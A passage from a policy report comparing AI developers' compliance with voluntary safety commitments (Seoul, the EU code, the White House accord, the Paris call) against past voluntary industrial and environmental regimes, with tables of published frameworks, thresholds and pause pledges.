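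RSPB campaigns for environmental protection and has an interest in showing that voluntary schemes fall short. Fewer than a fifth of the schemes had enough data for all three measures. Still, the gap between 64 percent and a third is large and suggests that the panel is too favourable. That makes sense, since people write about Montreal and INPO partly because they worked.

The results for corporate climate targets were different. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. They found that 88 companies missed their targets and another 320 companies' targets disappeared. If the other 633 companies met their targets, the compliance rate was 61 percent if disappeared targets count as failures, or 92 percent if they count as successes.

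As with the Seoul thresholds, each company chose its own target, so a high success rate may reflect easy targets more than effort. Companies that missed their targets also faced few consequences. Only three of them received media coverage, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant market reaction.

Most other reviews measure effect instead of compliance, and they are less encouraging. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, a study of programmes in richer countries, called their environmental effectiveness "often questionable". *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, an article in the magazine *Resources*, summarises case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan in which programmes changed emissions or energy use by 0 to 28 percent. For energy programmes, the effect was usually close to 5 percent.

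One of these cases shows that an industry can comply with a commitment that changes almost nothing. In 1995 German industry promised to cut its fuel consumption by up to 20 percent by 2005, and by 2000 it had fulfilled most of its commitments. But in cement, the only industry with enough data to check, fuel efficiency had improved no faster than over the previous two decades.

*Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Coglianese and Borck, 2009) reviews the research and provides a framework in which a programme's effect depends on how many companies join as well as how much each of them changes. Suppose companies responsible for 80 percent of an industry's risk sign a pledge and 67 percent of them keep it. If the signatories are equally risky, those keeping the pledge account for only 54 percent of the risk. Several developers close to the frontier never signed the Seoul commitments, so even a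 good compliance rate among signatories would leave some of the risk uncovered.

A long list of signatories is not a sign of strictness either. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) describes a "participation paradox", in which the programmes with the greatest rewards attract the fewest members because they have the most demanding requirements. One example was Performance Track, an EPA programme that gave recognition and lighter regulation to companies with good environmental records. At its peak it had about 575 members out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. Even in this select group, the agency's inspector general found many that had not met their commitments.

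### What made voluntary programmes work better

The reviews broadly agree that outside pressure helps. In the RSPB sample, 34 percent of schemes with supporting policies or a credible threat of regulation did at least moderately well on every measure available, compared with 8 percent of the rest. Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes work best when government can check companies' claims and can impose mandatory rules if needed. They add that even the successful programmes usually had small effects.

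Their best-studied example is 33/50, in which the EPA asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third and then by half. One study credited the programme with a 28 percent reduction in its first three years. Another found that companies had made most of the cuts before it began. In the chemical industry, the estimated benefit disappeared when researchers excluded from the analysis two ozone-depleting chemicals that companies had to phase out under the Montreal Protocol anyway.

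Sources disagree somewhat about how much incentives achieve. *Resources* reports that stronger rewards and penalties brought many more companies into energy programmes but only slightly changed what each company did. Denmark, for instance, refunded most or all of a carbon tax to energy-intensive firms that signed an efficiency agreement, and took the refund back if they broke it. Studies put the resulting savings at 2 to 8 percent.

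*When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective* (2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that the rigour of a programme's internal rules determined whether its members' environmental performance improved. A trade news report, Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), reported a similar finding about specific and challenging goals, based on an earlier analysis of nine studies. The Seoul commitments are weak in both their rules and their goals, because they have no inspector or penalties and companies write their own thresholds.

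These larger samples therefore support a wide range of compliance rates for conduct duties and a figure somewhat below 67 percent. The corporate climate targets are the exception, but they suggest that compliance is high mainly where companies choose promises that are easy to keep.

### Earlier comparisons of AI with other industries

Others have compared frontier AI with older industries, mostly to learn how to design rules rather than to predict whether companies will follow them. Simpson and colleagues use regulatory documents, incident statistics and case histories to draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They turn these into five recommendations for AI industry consortia and two for national regulators. RAND examined seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI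 risk thresholds* looks for common features of risk management in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals.

Nuclear power appears in all three comparisons, yet INPO is the regime least like frontier AI. It is still worth studying because it worked. But its success came with regular inspections, repairs that often paid for themselves, and a technology that changed slowly. Copying INPO's rules without those conditions may not produce the same compliance rate.

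*Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke's project for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies severe risks from advanced AI, is the closest precedent for the method used here. Loke collected 20 possible cases of scientists or companies restraining a technology themselves and rated each 5, 3 or 1 on three criteria: whether private actors led the effort, whether it concerned technology, and whether it addressed harm to outsiders. Loke then averaged the ratings, counting the first two criteria double.

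Seven cases seemed somewhat similar to AI, and six of them had enough information to study. Loke judged two of the six to be the most successful. In 1939 and 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues tried to keep nuclear research from reaching Germany, and in 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Self-governance seemed more likely where the risk was salient, the government might step in, the field was small, and support came from respected scientists and from either journals or large customers.

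Of Loke's criteria, only the size of the field corresponds directly to one of the five features here. Loke also wanted to score conflicting interests, meaning differences in what each participant would have to pay or would prefer, which would have been close to the cost of compliance, but could not find enough information in the hour allowed for each case.

The two exercises overlap on DNA synthesis. Loke adds that large pharmaceutical companies, which buy a lot of synthetic DNA, pushed their suppliers to screen orders, a pressure the five features leave out. Big customers of AI developers could apply similar pressure, which would make keeping a promise more valuable even if no government acted. But Loke was asking when self-governance efforts begin. The success of Szilard and Asilomar is also weaker evidence about commercial pledges, because scientists who delay a paper do not lose a market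 to a competitor.

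## How far companies have kept the Seoul commitments

If the 20 signatories had complied at the rates seen in past regimes, about 19 would have met a typical paper duty and about 13 a typical conduct duty. Far fewer than 19 kept the promise to publish a safety framework, which is the easiest commitment to check.

### Who published a framework

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments had published a frontier AI safety policy, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had not: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. IBM had instead published a summary of its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung a framework for AI that runs on a user's own device.

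The count was almost the same at the deadline. An earlier METR list, made before OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, has 11 companies, and only Nvidia was added later. xAI's framework was still a draft, so a strict count would be ten.

The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to publish safety policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had policies before Seoul. Of the other 13 original signatories, seven (54 percent) later published one. Five of those seven (Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) released theirs around the time of the Paris summit, as Wildeford reported from Paris in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*.

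Companies that missed the deadline faced few consequences. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, points out that the summit programme included no follow-up on the promised frameworks. In the inequality, *p* was close to 1 because anyone could see which companies had published nothing, but *L* was close to zero.

The compliance rate depends on which companies are counted and what a framework has to contain. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements* study records which of the 12 frameworks include each of several elements. The table combines these findings with three possible denominators. The five frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

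| What the company had published by December 2025 | All 20 signatories | Original 16 | Five frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | 12 (60%) | 10 (63%) | 5 (100%) |
| Capability thresholds | 9 (45%) | 8 (50%) | 5 (100%) |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 (45%) | 9 (56%) | 5 (100%) |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 (40%) | 6 (38%) | 4 (80%) |
| All of these | 6 (30%) | 6 (38%) | 4 (80%) |

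Counting IBM's and Samsung's documents as frameworks would raise the first row to 70 percent of all signatories and 75 percent of the original 16. The figure for frontier developers also depends on which companies are included. Adding Mistral and Zhipu, which compete with the leaders but are some way behind them, lowers it from 100 to 71 percent.

Nationality matters about as much as closeness to the frontier. Nine of the 11 American signatories had published a framework (82 percent), compared with three of the nine others (33 percent). None of the three Chinese companies among those nine had published one. The two explanations are hard to separate because the most capable developers are American.

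### What the frameworks contain

A company can publish a framework that leaves out part of what it promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the original 16 signatories shortly after the deadline and found that six (38 percent) had publicly met every component of the commitment.

Six of the 16 had no framework on METR's list. If all six were among the ten, the other four, including Meta and xAI, had published frameworks that fell short. The Midas Project gave six F grades, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. It also found every company's risk thresholds vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

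The last row of the table above also gives 38 percent for the original 16 companies, but the two sets of six differ. METR's six include Meta and The Midas Project's do not, probably because METR records whether an element is present, while The Midas Project judged whether it fulfilled the promise.

The study by Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the risk-management non-profit SaferAI, is much more detailed. The median score of the 12 frameworks on its 65 weighted criteria was 18 percent. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent.

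Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score of a hypothetical framework that matched the best existing practice on every criterion. Across the 65 criteria, this composite scores 54 percent, three times the median. For example, if company A scored 60 and 10 percent on two equally weighted criteria and company B scored 20 and 50 percent, each would average 35 percent, but a framework that combined A's practice on the first with B's on the second would average 55 percent.

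| Part of the framework | Median score | Composite of best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because companies can copy audit committees and risk officers from other industries. No mature method exists for analysing the risks of frontier AI, and even the composite scores only 39 percent in that area.

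These figures are not compliance rates, because the criteria require much more than the Seoul text does. Companies lose points for not having an executive risk officer, for example, though they never promised in Seoul to appoint one. The scores also measure written commitments rather than behaviour, so a company that keeps every promise in a short framework could score far lower than one that ignores a detailed framework.

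Some of the criteria do overlap with the Seoul clauses, and a low score on those suggests weak compliance. Under the Seoul text, it must be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. So some of the nine companies that METR counts as having thresholds have ones that an outsider could not apply.

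Clause VI commits companies to developing and regularly reviewing internal accountability systems. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often left it unclear who would make the final decision.

### Public evidence of conduct

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the widest public assessment of what companies actually do. For its summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai (the current name of Zhipu.ai) and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

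Seven of the nine companies, all except DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, signed the Seoul commitments. The indicator that tracks those commitments directly shows that Z.ai and Mistral still had no published framework, and describes how far the other five had put theirs into practice. The institute's Winter 2025 edition used the same scale.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Substantially implemented | Substantially implemented |
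| OpenAI | In progress | In progress |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | In progress |
| Meta | Unclear | Substantially implemented |
| xAI | Substantially implemented | In progress |

In summer 2026, two of the seven signatories (29 percent) met the standard of substantial implementation, and five (71 percent) met a looser standard that counts work in progress.

Both rates depend heavily on what companies say about themselves, because the highest rating is based on survey answers that the institute cannot verify. xAI, for example, had the highest rating in winter but lost it in summer, when it did not return the survey. The summer reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. Either xAI got much worse in half a year or the winter rating was too generous.

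The index's grades for risk assessment are closer to the promise in clause I, because they cover tests that companies have run rather than tests they say they will run. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D-, and Z.ai and Mistral an F. Three of the seven signatories (43 percent) kept the promise if the pass mark is a C, and five (71 percent) did if any grade above an F counts. Both cut-offs are arbitrary, but a rate outside that range would be hard to defend on this evidence.

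Even the leading companies have gaps. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after, which suggests that the company has sometimes evaluated them afterwards. Whether that breaches clause I depends on whether internal use counts as deployment, a term the commitments do not define.

Signing may also have made little difference. Z.ai signed and Alibaba Cloud did not, yet their overall scores were 0.88 and 0.87 out of 4.3. They are a fairer comparison than most because both are Chinese developers under the same regulators, but one pair is too few for a firm conclusion.

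Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that its panel includes several prominent people who share its concerns. This partiality shows in some of the indicators. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and another records whether it answered the institute's own survey, neither of which the Seoul commitments require. The facts in the index, such as which companies have published a framework, are safer to use than the grades.

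Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source work like its own. It said that its customers can fine-tune its models and add the safety controls they need, and that it sees a danger in a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. This is a reasonable objection to some of the grades, because developers of open-weight models have fewer ways to control how people use them. But it does not explain why Mistral has not published a framework, since Meta also had open-weight models when it published one. A developer that cannot withdraw a model after release also has more reason to assess it beforehand.

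Mistral may have a framework that the public cannot see. It has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to supply one to the EU's AI Office. Supplying it only to that office would not meet Mistral's Seoul commitment to publish its framework.

### The retreat from promises to pause

The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger level, which is its most serious finding for clause IV. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks contained thresholds and both kinds of halting condition in METR's December 2025 count. The index does not grade the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

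Some of these escape clauses predate the retreat. They were in the frameworks that Google and Meta published in February 2025, which were supposed to fulfil the Seoul commitments. Google warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta limited its security measures to those that were technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, goes further in the Future of Life Institute's summary, saying that companies now plan to release new systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. OpenAI's later conduct fits this poorly, since it paused some of its training twice that summer and autumn and shelved a finished model. A company that weakens a promise can still act as the old promise required, but it is no longer obliged to do so the next time, when it may have more to lose.

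In the clearest case, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 with version 3.0, which dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to the news site Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The institute has called on Anthropic to reverse the change. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions, up to 3.4.

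### Whether rewriting a threshold breaks the promise

The Seoul text, as archived by AGORA, allows companies to revise their approach if they publicly explain why, so rewriting a threshold is not automatically a breach. Whether it is one depends largely on when and why the company rewrites it.

Suppose a developer promises in January not to release any model that can attack a power grid without human help. In March it raises this threshold because new research shows that such attacks nearly always fail, and it publishes the research. The developer has still kept the commitments, because it changed the threshold in response to new evidence and gave its reasons.

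In another case, the threshold is still in place in June, when tests show that a new model has crossed it. The developer raises the threshold the same week and releases the model. It may again publish a reason, but clause IV refers to "pre-defined thresholds", and this threshold was chosen to fit a finished model. The release would therefore be a breach in substance, though the company could dispute that.

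A developer could also keep the same threshold but change what happens when a model crosses it. It might announce that it will release the model anyway if a rival already sells a similar one. Clause IV has no exception for competition, and a rival's release is not an advance in the science of AI risk.

Anthropic's revision, as Semafor described it, looks most like this last case. If so, it conflicts with the half of clause IV that commits companies to a written process for continuing work only if the remaining risk stays below the threshold. Anthropic would break the other half only by developing or deploying a model whose risks it could not bring below the threshold, and there seems to be no public evidence that it has done so.

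Anthropic could defend itself by pointing out that the text allows companies to define thresholds using deployment contexts and other relevant risk factors. If a rival already offers an equally dangerous model, one more may add little risk, so a threshold for added risk might never be crossed. The text doesn't rule out such a threshold, but every company could then proceed as soon as one of them had, and the promise would protect nobody when it mattered most. Stelling and colleagues similarly warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry lower its standards over time.

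Compliance is easier to judge when a company weakens its framework without saying why, because this breaks the Seoul promise of transparency even if the change is sensible. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders struggle to tell such cases from legitimate changes without a log of revisions.

### The White House commitments as a second sample

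Ten of the 16 companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House also signed the Seoul commitments. Wang and colleagues (see the discussion of observability) gave the 16 companies an average score of 53 percent on the White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent.

Each indicator is a yes-or-no question, so the average company score equals the average share of companies that met each indicator. This makes it much closer to a compliance rate than SaferAI's scores are, though the true rate was probably higher because companies that disclosed nothing about an indicator were counted as failing it. The average for securing model weights was 17 percent.

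The six highest scorers were the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Each scored at least 60 percent. All six have also published a Seoul framework, compared with six of the other 14 Seoul signatories (43 percent). These companies are also among the largest and most closely watched, so forum membership may have had little to do with their results.

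### Observed rates beside the implied ones

The implied figures below are the weighted means from the panel, with the range of the three nearest regimes in parentheses.

| Duty | Implied rate | Observed rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | 97% (83–100) | 55% soon after the deadline, 60% by December 2025 | Forecast much too high |
| Set thresholds in it | 97% (83–100) | 45% | Forecast much too high |
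| Test models before release | 67% (20–80) | 43–71% of the seven signatories in the index | Consistent, on weak evidence |
| Hold back a model above the threshold | 67% (20–80) | No clear public breach, and no way to confirm compliance | Cannot be judged |
| Secure model weights | 67% (20–80) | At least 17%, from the White House sample | Cannot be judged |

The paper forecast failed, and the choice of denominator does not change that. Counting IBM and Samsung raises the rate only to 70 percent. Other companies may have published since December 2025, but Z.ai and Mistral had not by June 2026, so the rate then was at most 90 percent. The five frontier developers were the only group in which every company published, and one would least expect them to miss such an easy target.

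One cause is that most of the panel's paper rates count companies that joined a scheme. The equivalent for Seoul would be counting signatures, which also gives a rate of 100 percent. Companies also faced few consequences for missing the deadline, and many signatories had no model near the frontier, so they may have seen little point in a document about frontier risks.

The argument about cost fits the commitments that companies could meet on paper, since fewer companies met the ones that could later prove expensive. Sixty percent of signatories published a framework, but only 40 percent wrote down a condition for halting development.

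For testing, the observed range includes both the forecast of 67 percent and the 43 percent average of past promises that were both costly and hard to observe, so the record so far is consistent with either forecast. It also covers only seven of the 20 signatories, mostly stronger developers, whose rate is probably better than that of the rest.

Outsiders cannot check the conduct promise in clause IV, for a different reason. They would need a threshold, a stated condition for stopping, and evidence about a model that came close to the threshold. In December 2025, only six of the 20 signatories had the first two in writing, so at most those six could have shown that they were keeping the promise, even if others were keeping it too. The four companies that the institute says have weakened or dropped their promises to pause are all among those six.

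## What the comparison implies for commitments made after Seoul

Outsiders could not tell whether companies kept the most important Seoul promise, which was to hold back models they could not make safe. Since Seoul, developers have made five more sets of commitments, four of which give outsiders some part in checking models or safeguards.

### Frontier AI's scores in late 2026

Only one of the five scores has changed since May 2024. Availability of substitutes rose from 2 to 3 because developers now sell safeguarded versions of models they consider dangerous. Observability improved too, but not enough to change its rounded score.

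| Row | Distance, May 2024 | Distance, late 2026 | Weight, late 2026 | Conduct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 80 |
| Breast-milk substitutes code | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 20 |
| European carmakers' agreement | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 71 |
| Chipmakers' PFC goal | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 100 |
| Tanker discharge limits | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.70 | 40 |
| Responsible Care | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.70 | 30 |
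| Montreal Protocol | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.65 | 99 |
| Tanker equipment rules | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 95 |
| INPO | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 95 |

Frontier AI's industry structure has moved closer to that of every past regime except the breast-milk code, whose companies had no other products to sell. The three nearest regimes are the same as before, so their ranges are also unchanged. The implied compliance rates are 68 percent for conduct and 97 percent for paper, both within one percentage point of the May 2024 figures.

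The newer commitments could change observability much more than the past two years have. If outside auditors raised its score from 2 to 4, the carmakers' regime would become the closest match, but the weighted mean would rise only to 70 percent. Grouping the regimes by cost and observability suggests a bigger gain. The four that were costly to obey and hard to observe average 43 percent, compared with 83 percent for the two that were costly but easy to observe. Two regimes are thin evidence, though, and frontier AI would score a 4 only if auditors checked what companies do instead of reading their paperwork.

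### The Chinese commitments and the EU code

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments of China's AI industry alliance. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, none of which had signed in Seoul. The companies promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about risks. The text appears to have no equivalent of clause IV, the Seoul promise to stop when safeguards fall short, and it carries no penalties.

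The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is much more demanding. Its safety and security chapter requires developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework, send it to the EU's AI Office, and give the office a report on each model before putting it on the market. In most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators. They must report serious incidents by set deadlines, such as five days for a major cybersecurity breach.

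Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the AI Act behind it is law. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show it some other way. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, had 26 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the list.

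### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One of its proposals was to embed outside evaluators in the companies that build frontier models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, as the Indian news agency ANI reported.

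These are the only post-Seoul pledges that resemble what INPO does. An evaluator who works inside a company can see training runs and internal uses, which are almost invisible from outside. But INPO's inspectors answer to an institute that every nuclear operator belongs to, and no single operator can dismiss them. An evaluator invited in by a company depends on that company for continued access, and may be slow to report something that embarrasses it.

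### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord, also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four duties at length:

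1. Monitor models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, and ensure that they do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to fix problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
4. Put an independent committee of the board in charge of overseeing all this.

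The second half of the first duty is stricter than anything in the Seoul text. It has no threshold and no qualifier such as "as appropriate", so one unauthorised break-in by a model would breach it. The other three duties are easier to meet because they mostly require a company to appoint people, some of whom were already in place. OpenAI's board, for example, has had a safety and security committee since 2024.

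The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, officials met the signatories and agreed on some. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them, citing a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, which is a weaker promise.

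A company that misses these dates faces no formal penalty under the accord. The law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that Trump called it "morally binding" instead. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) makes the same point in its headline.

The auditors are the most promising part of the accord, but the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore pick its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine. Two people from audit firms have objected to this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord's independent assessment arrangements a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that without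 rules, careless auditors will undercut careful ones.

Both would gain from rules that favour established firms, but the chemical industry's experience with auditors that companies chose supports them. Under the accord, too, an auditor that finds fault risks losing the client, and the client has no duty to publish the findings.

### The Paris call

President Macron's Paris call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November 2026. The Dutch and Canadian governments published different lists of signatories. The Dutch copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies. The Canadian copy, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil-society groups. It also states that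 the list is still open, which probably accounts for the differences.

The texts differ by one important word, "verification". The Canadian copy calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and the French president's copy, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add verification to that list.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia appear on both lists, and xAI appears on neither. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The American Treasury secretary did attend the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

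Developers made three fairly concrete promises in Paris. They will disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, though only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", so a company could comply by carrying on as before. And they will build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

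Of the promises in these texts, the shutdown promise is most like the tanker equipment rules, because an auditor could ask to see the mechanism work. But a separate ballast tank prevents pollution on every voyage without anyone deciding to use it, while a shutdown mechanism works only if someone decides to stop a valuable model. It also can't stop copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, which is presumably why the text says "within their control".

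The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This promise requires nothing of them where an authority has neither set nor recognised any standards. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

### Who stayed out

| Developer | Seoul | Chinese commitments | EU code (August 2025 list) | White House accord | Paris call |
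|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | – | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | – | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | – | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | No | No | No |

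Only Anthropic and OpenAI have joined every commitment outside China, and both also made the embedded-evaluator pledges. They already had the most complete safety policies before Seoul, so their signatures probably change less than Meta's or xAI's would.

DeepSeek and Alibaba build some of the leading open-weight models but have signed only the Chinese commitments. They could therefore win customers from a developer that withheld a model to comply with a different set of commitments.

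### Promises with the law behind them

A company's promise can gain legal force if a legislature turns it into a duty or if an authority can punish the company for misleading people about it.

The EU has done the first. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the earlier example of a model that raises revenue by 10 percent, a two-month delay costs 1.7 percent of a year's revenue. A company that cared only about money would accept that delay if it thought releasing the model without the delay carried more than a 56 percent chance of the maximum fine.

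However, the Act bases the maximum fine on revenue from the previous financial year, and these companies grow very fast. If a developer's revenue has tripled since then, the maximum is only 1 percent of its current revenue. The fine would then cost less than the delay, even if the developer were certain to receive it.

The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, which resembles detaining a tanker in port. This power is more drastic than a fine because European customers would lose the model too, so the Commission may be reluctant to use it.

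California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore enforce two of the most doubtful Seoul promises, that companies will follow their frameworks and that they will explain changes to them. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

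The state fines are much smaller than the EU's. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A two-month delay would cost Anthropic about $1.1 billion. These laws will therefore influence large developers mostly through publicity, lawsuits and required disclosures.

Legal duties like California's also give companies a reason to promise less. If breaking a framework is illegal, a company's lawyers will want it to say "may consider pausing" rather than "will pause". Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards in February 2026, the month after California's law took effect. There is no evidence that the law caused that decision, but the incentive will remain as more states pass such laws.

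### Could the FTC punish a broken promise?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. The argument for extending this to AI safety is that if a company says publicly that it will not release a model without certain safeguards, customers may rely on that statement, and releasing the model anyway would have misled them.

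The accord may have strengthened this argument. Its signatories say that the four layers of controls will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, which makes it harder for them to claim later that no customer was meant to rely on the controls. They also declare that each company is committed to the controls whether or not the law requires them.

The FTC would face several obstacles. A claim counts as deceptive only if it is likely to affect what customers do, and the FTC would struggle to show that a company had broken a vague promise. A first offence seldom leads to a fine. The company usually accepts an order, and only breaking that order brings large penalties. Facebook, for example, settled with the FTC over its privacy promises in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement.

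The FTC has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expects the agency to compel documents and testimony from executives. The investigation covers potentially deceptive practices and consumer risks, but no public information shows that it targets safety commitments. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that keep out competitors.

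Other parts of the federal government are moving in the same direction. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, of which Ferguson is a vice chair, is considering how existing liability law applies to AI companies. It adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), and its first report is due around the start of February 2027. On 3 December, the Justice Department issued guidance for prosecutors judging companies' AI compliance programmes. *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (STL.News, 2026) reported that the guidance emphasises continuous monitoring and independent testing. Neither the task force nor the guidance creates a new duty, but a company that ignored its own auditor would look worse to a prosecutor.

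Congress could go further after the November elections, which gave Democrats majorities in both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned revision of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The revised bill would override state laws only where they are weaker. But Trump has resisted mandatory rules, and Democrats, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, are short of the two-thirds needed to overcome a veto.

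### How much legal force adds

Comparing the panel's treaty-backed regimes with its voluntary ones gives a rough estimate of how much legal force adds to compliance. The estimate depends on whether INPO and the code on marketing breast-milk substitutes count as voluntary, since INPO's members also answer to a federal regulator and only some countries have made the code law.

| Comparison | Rate with legal force | Rate without | Difference |
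|---|---|---|---|
| Three treaty rows against the four purely voluntary rows | 78% | 70% | 8 points |
| Three treaty rows against all six others | 78% | 66% | 12 points |
| The same, with INPO counted as legally backed | 82% | 60% | 22 points |

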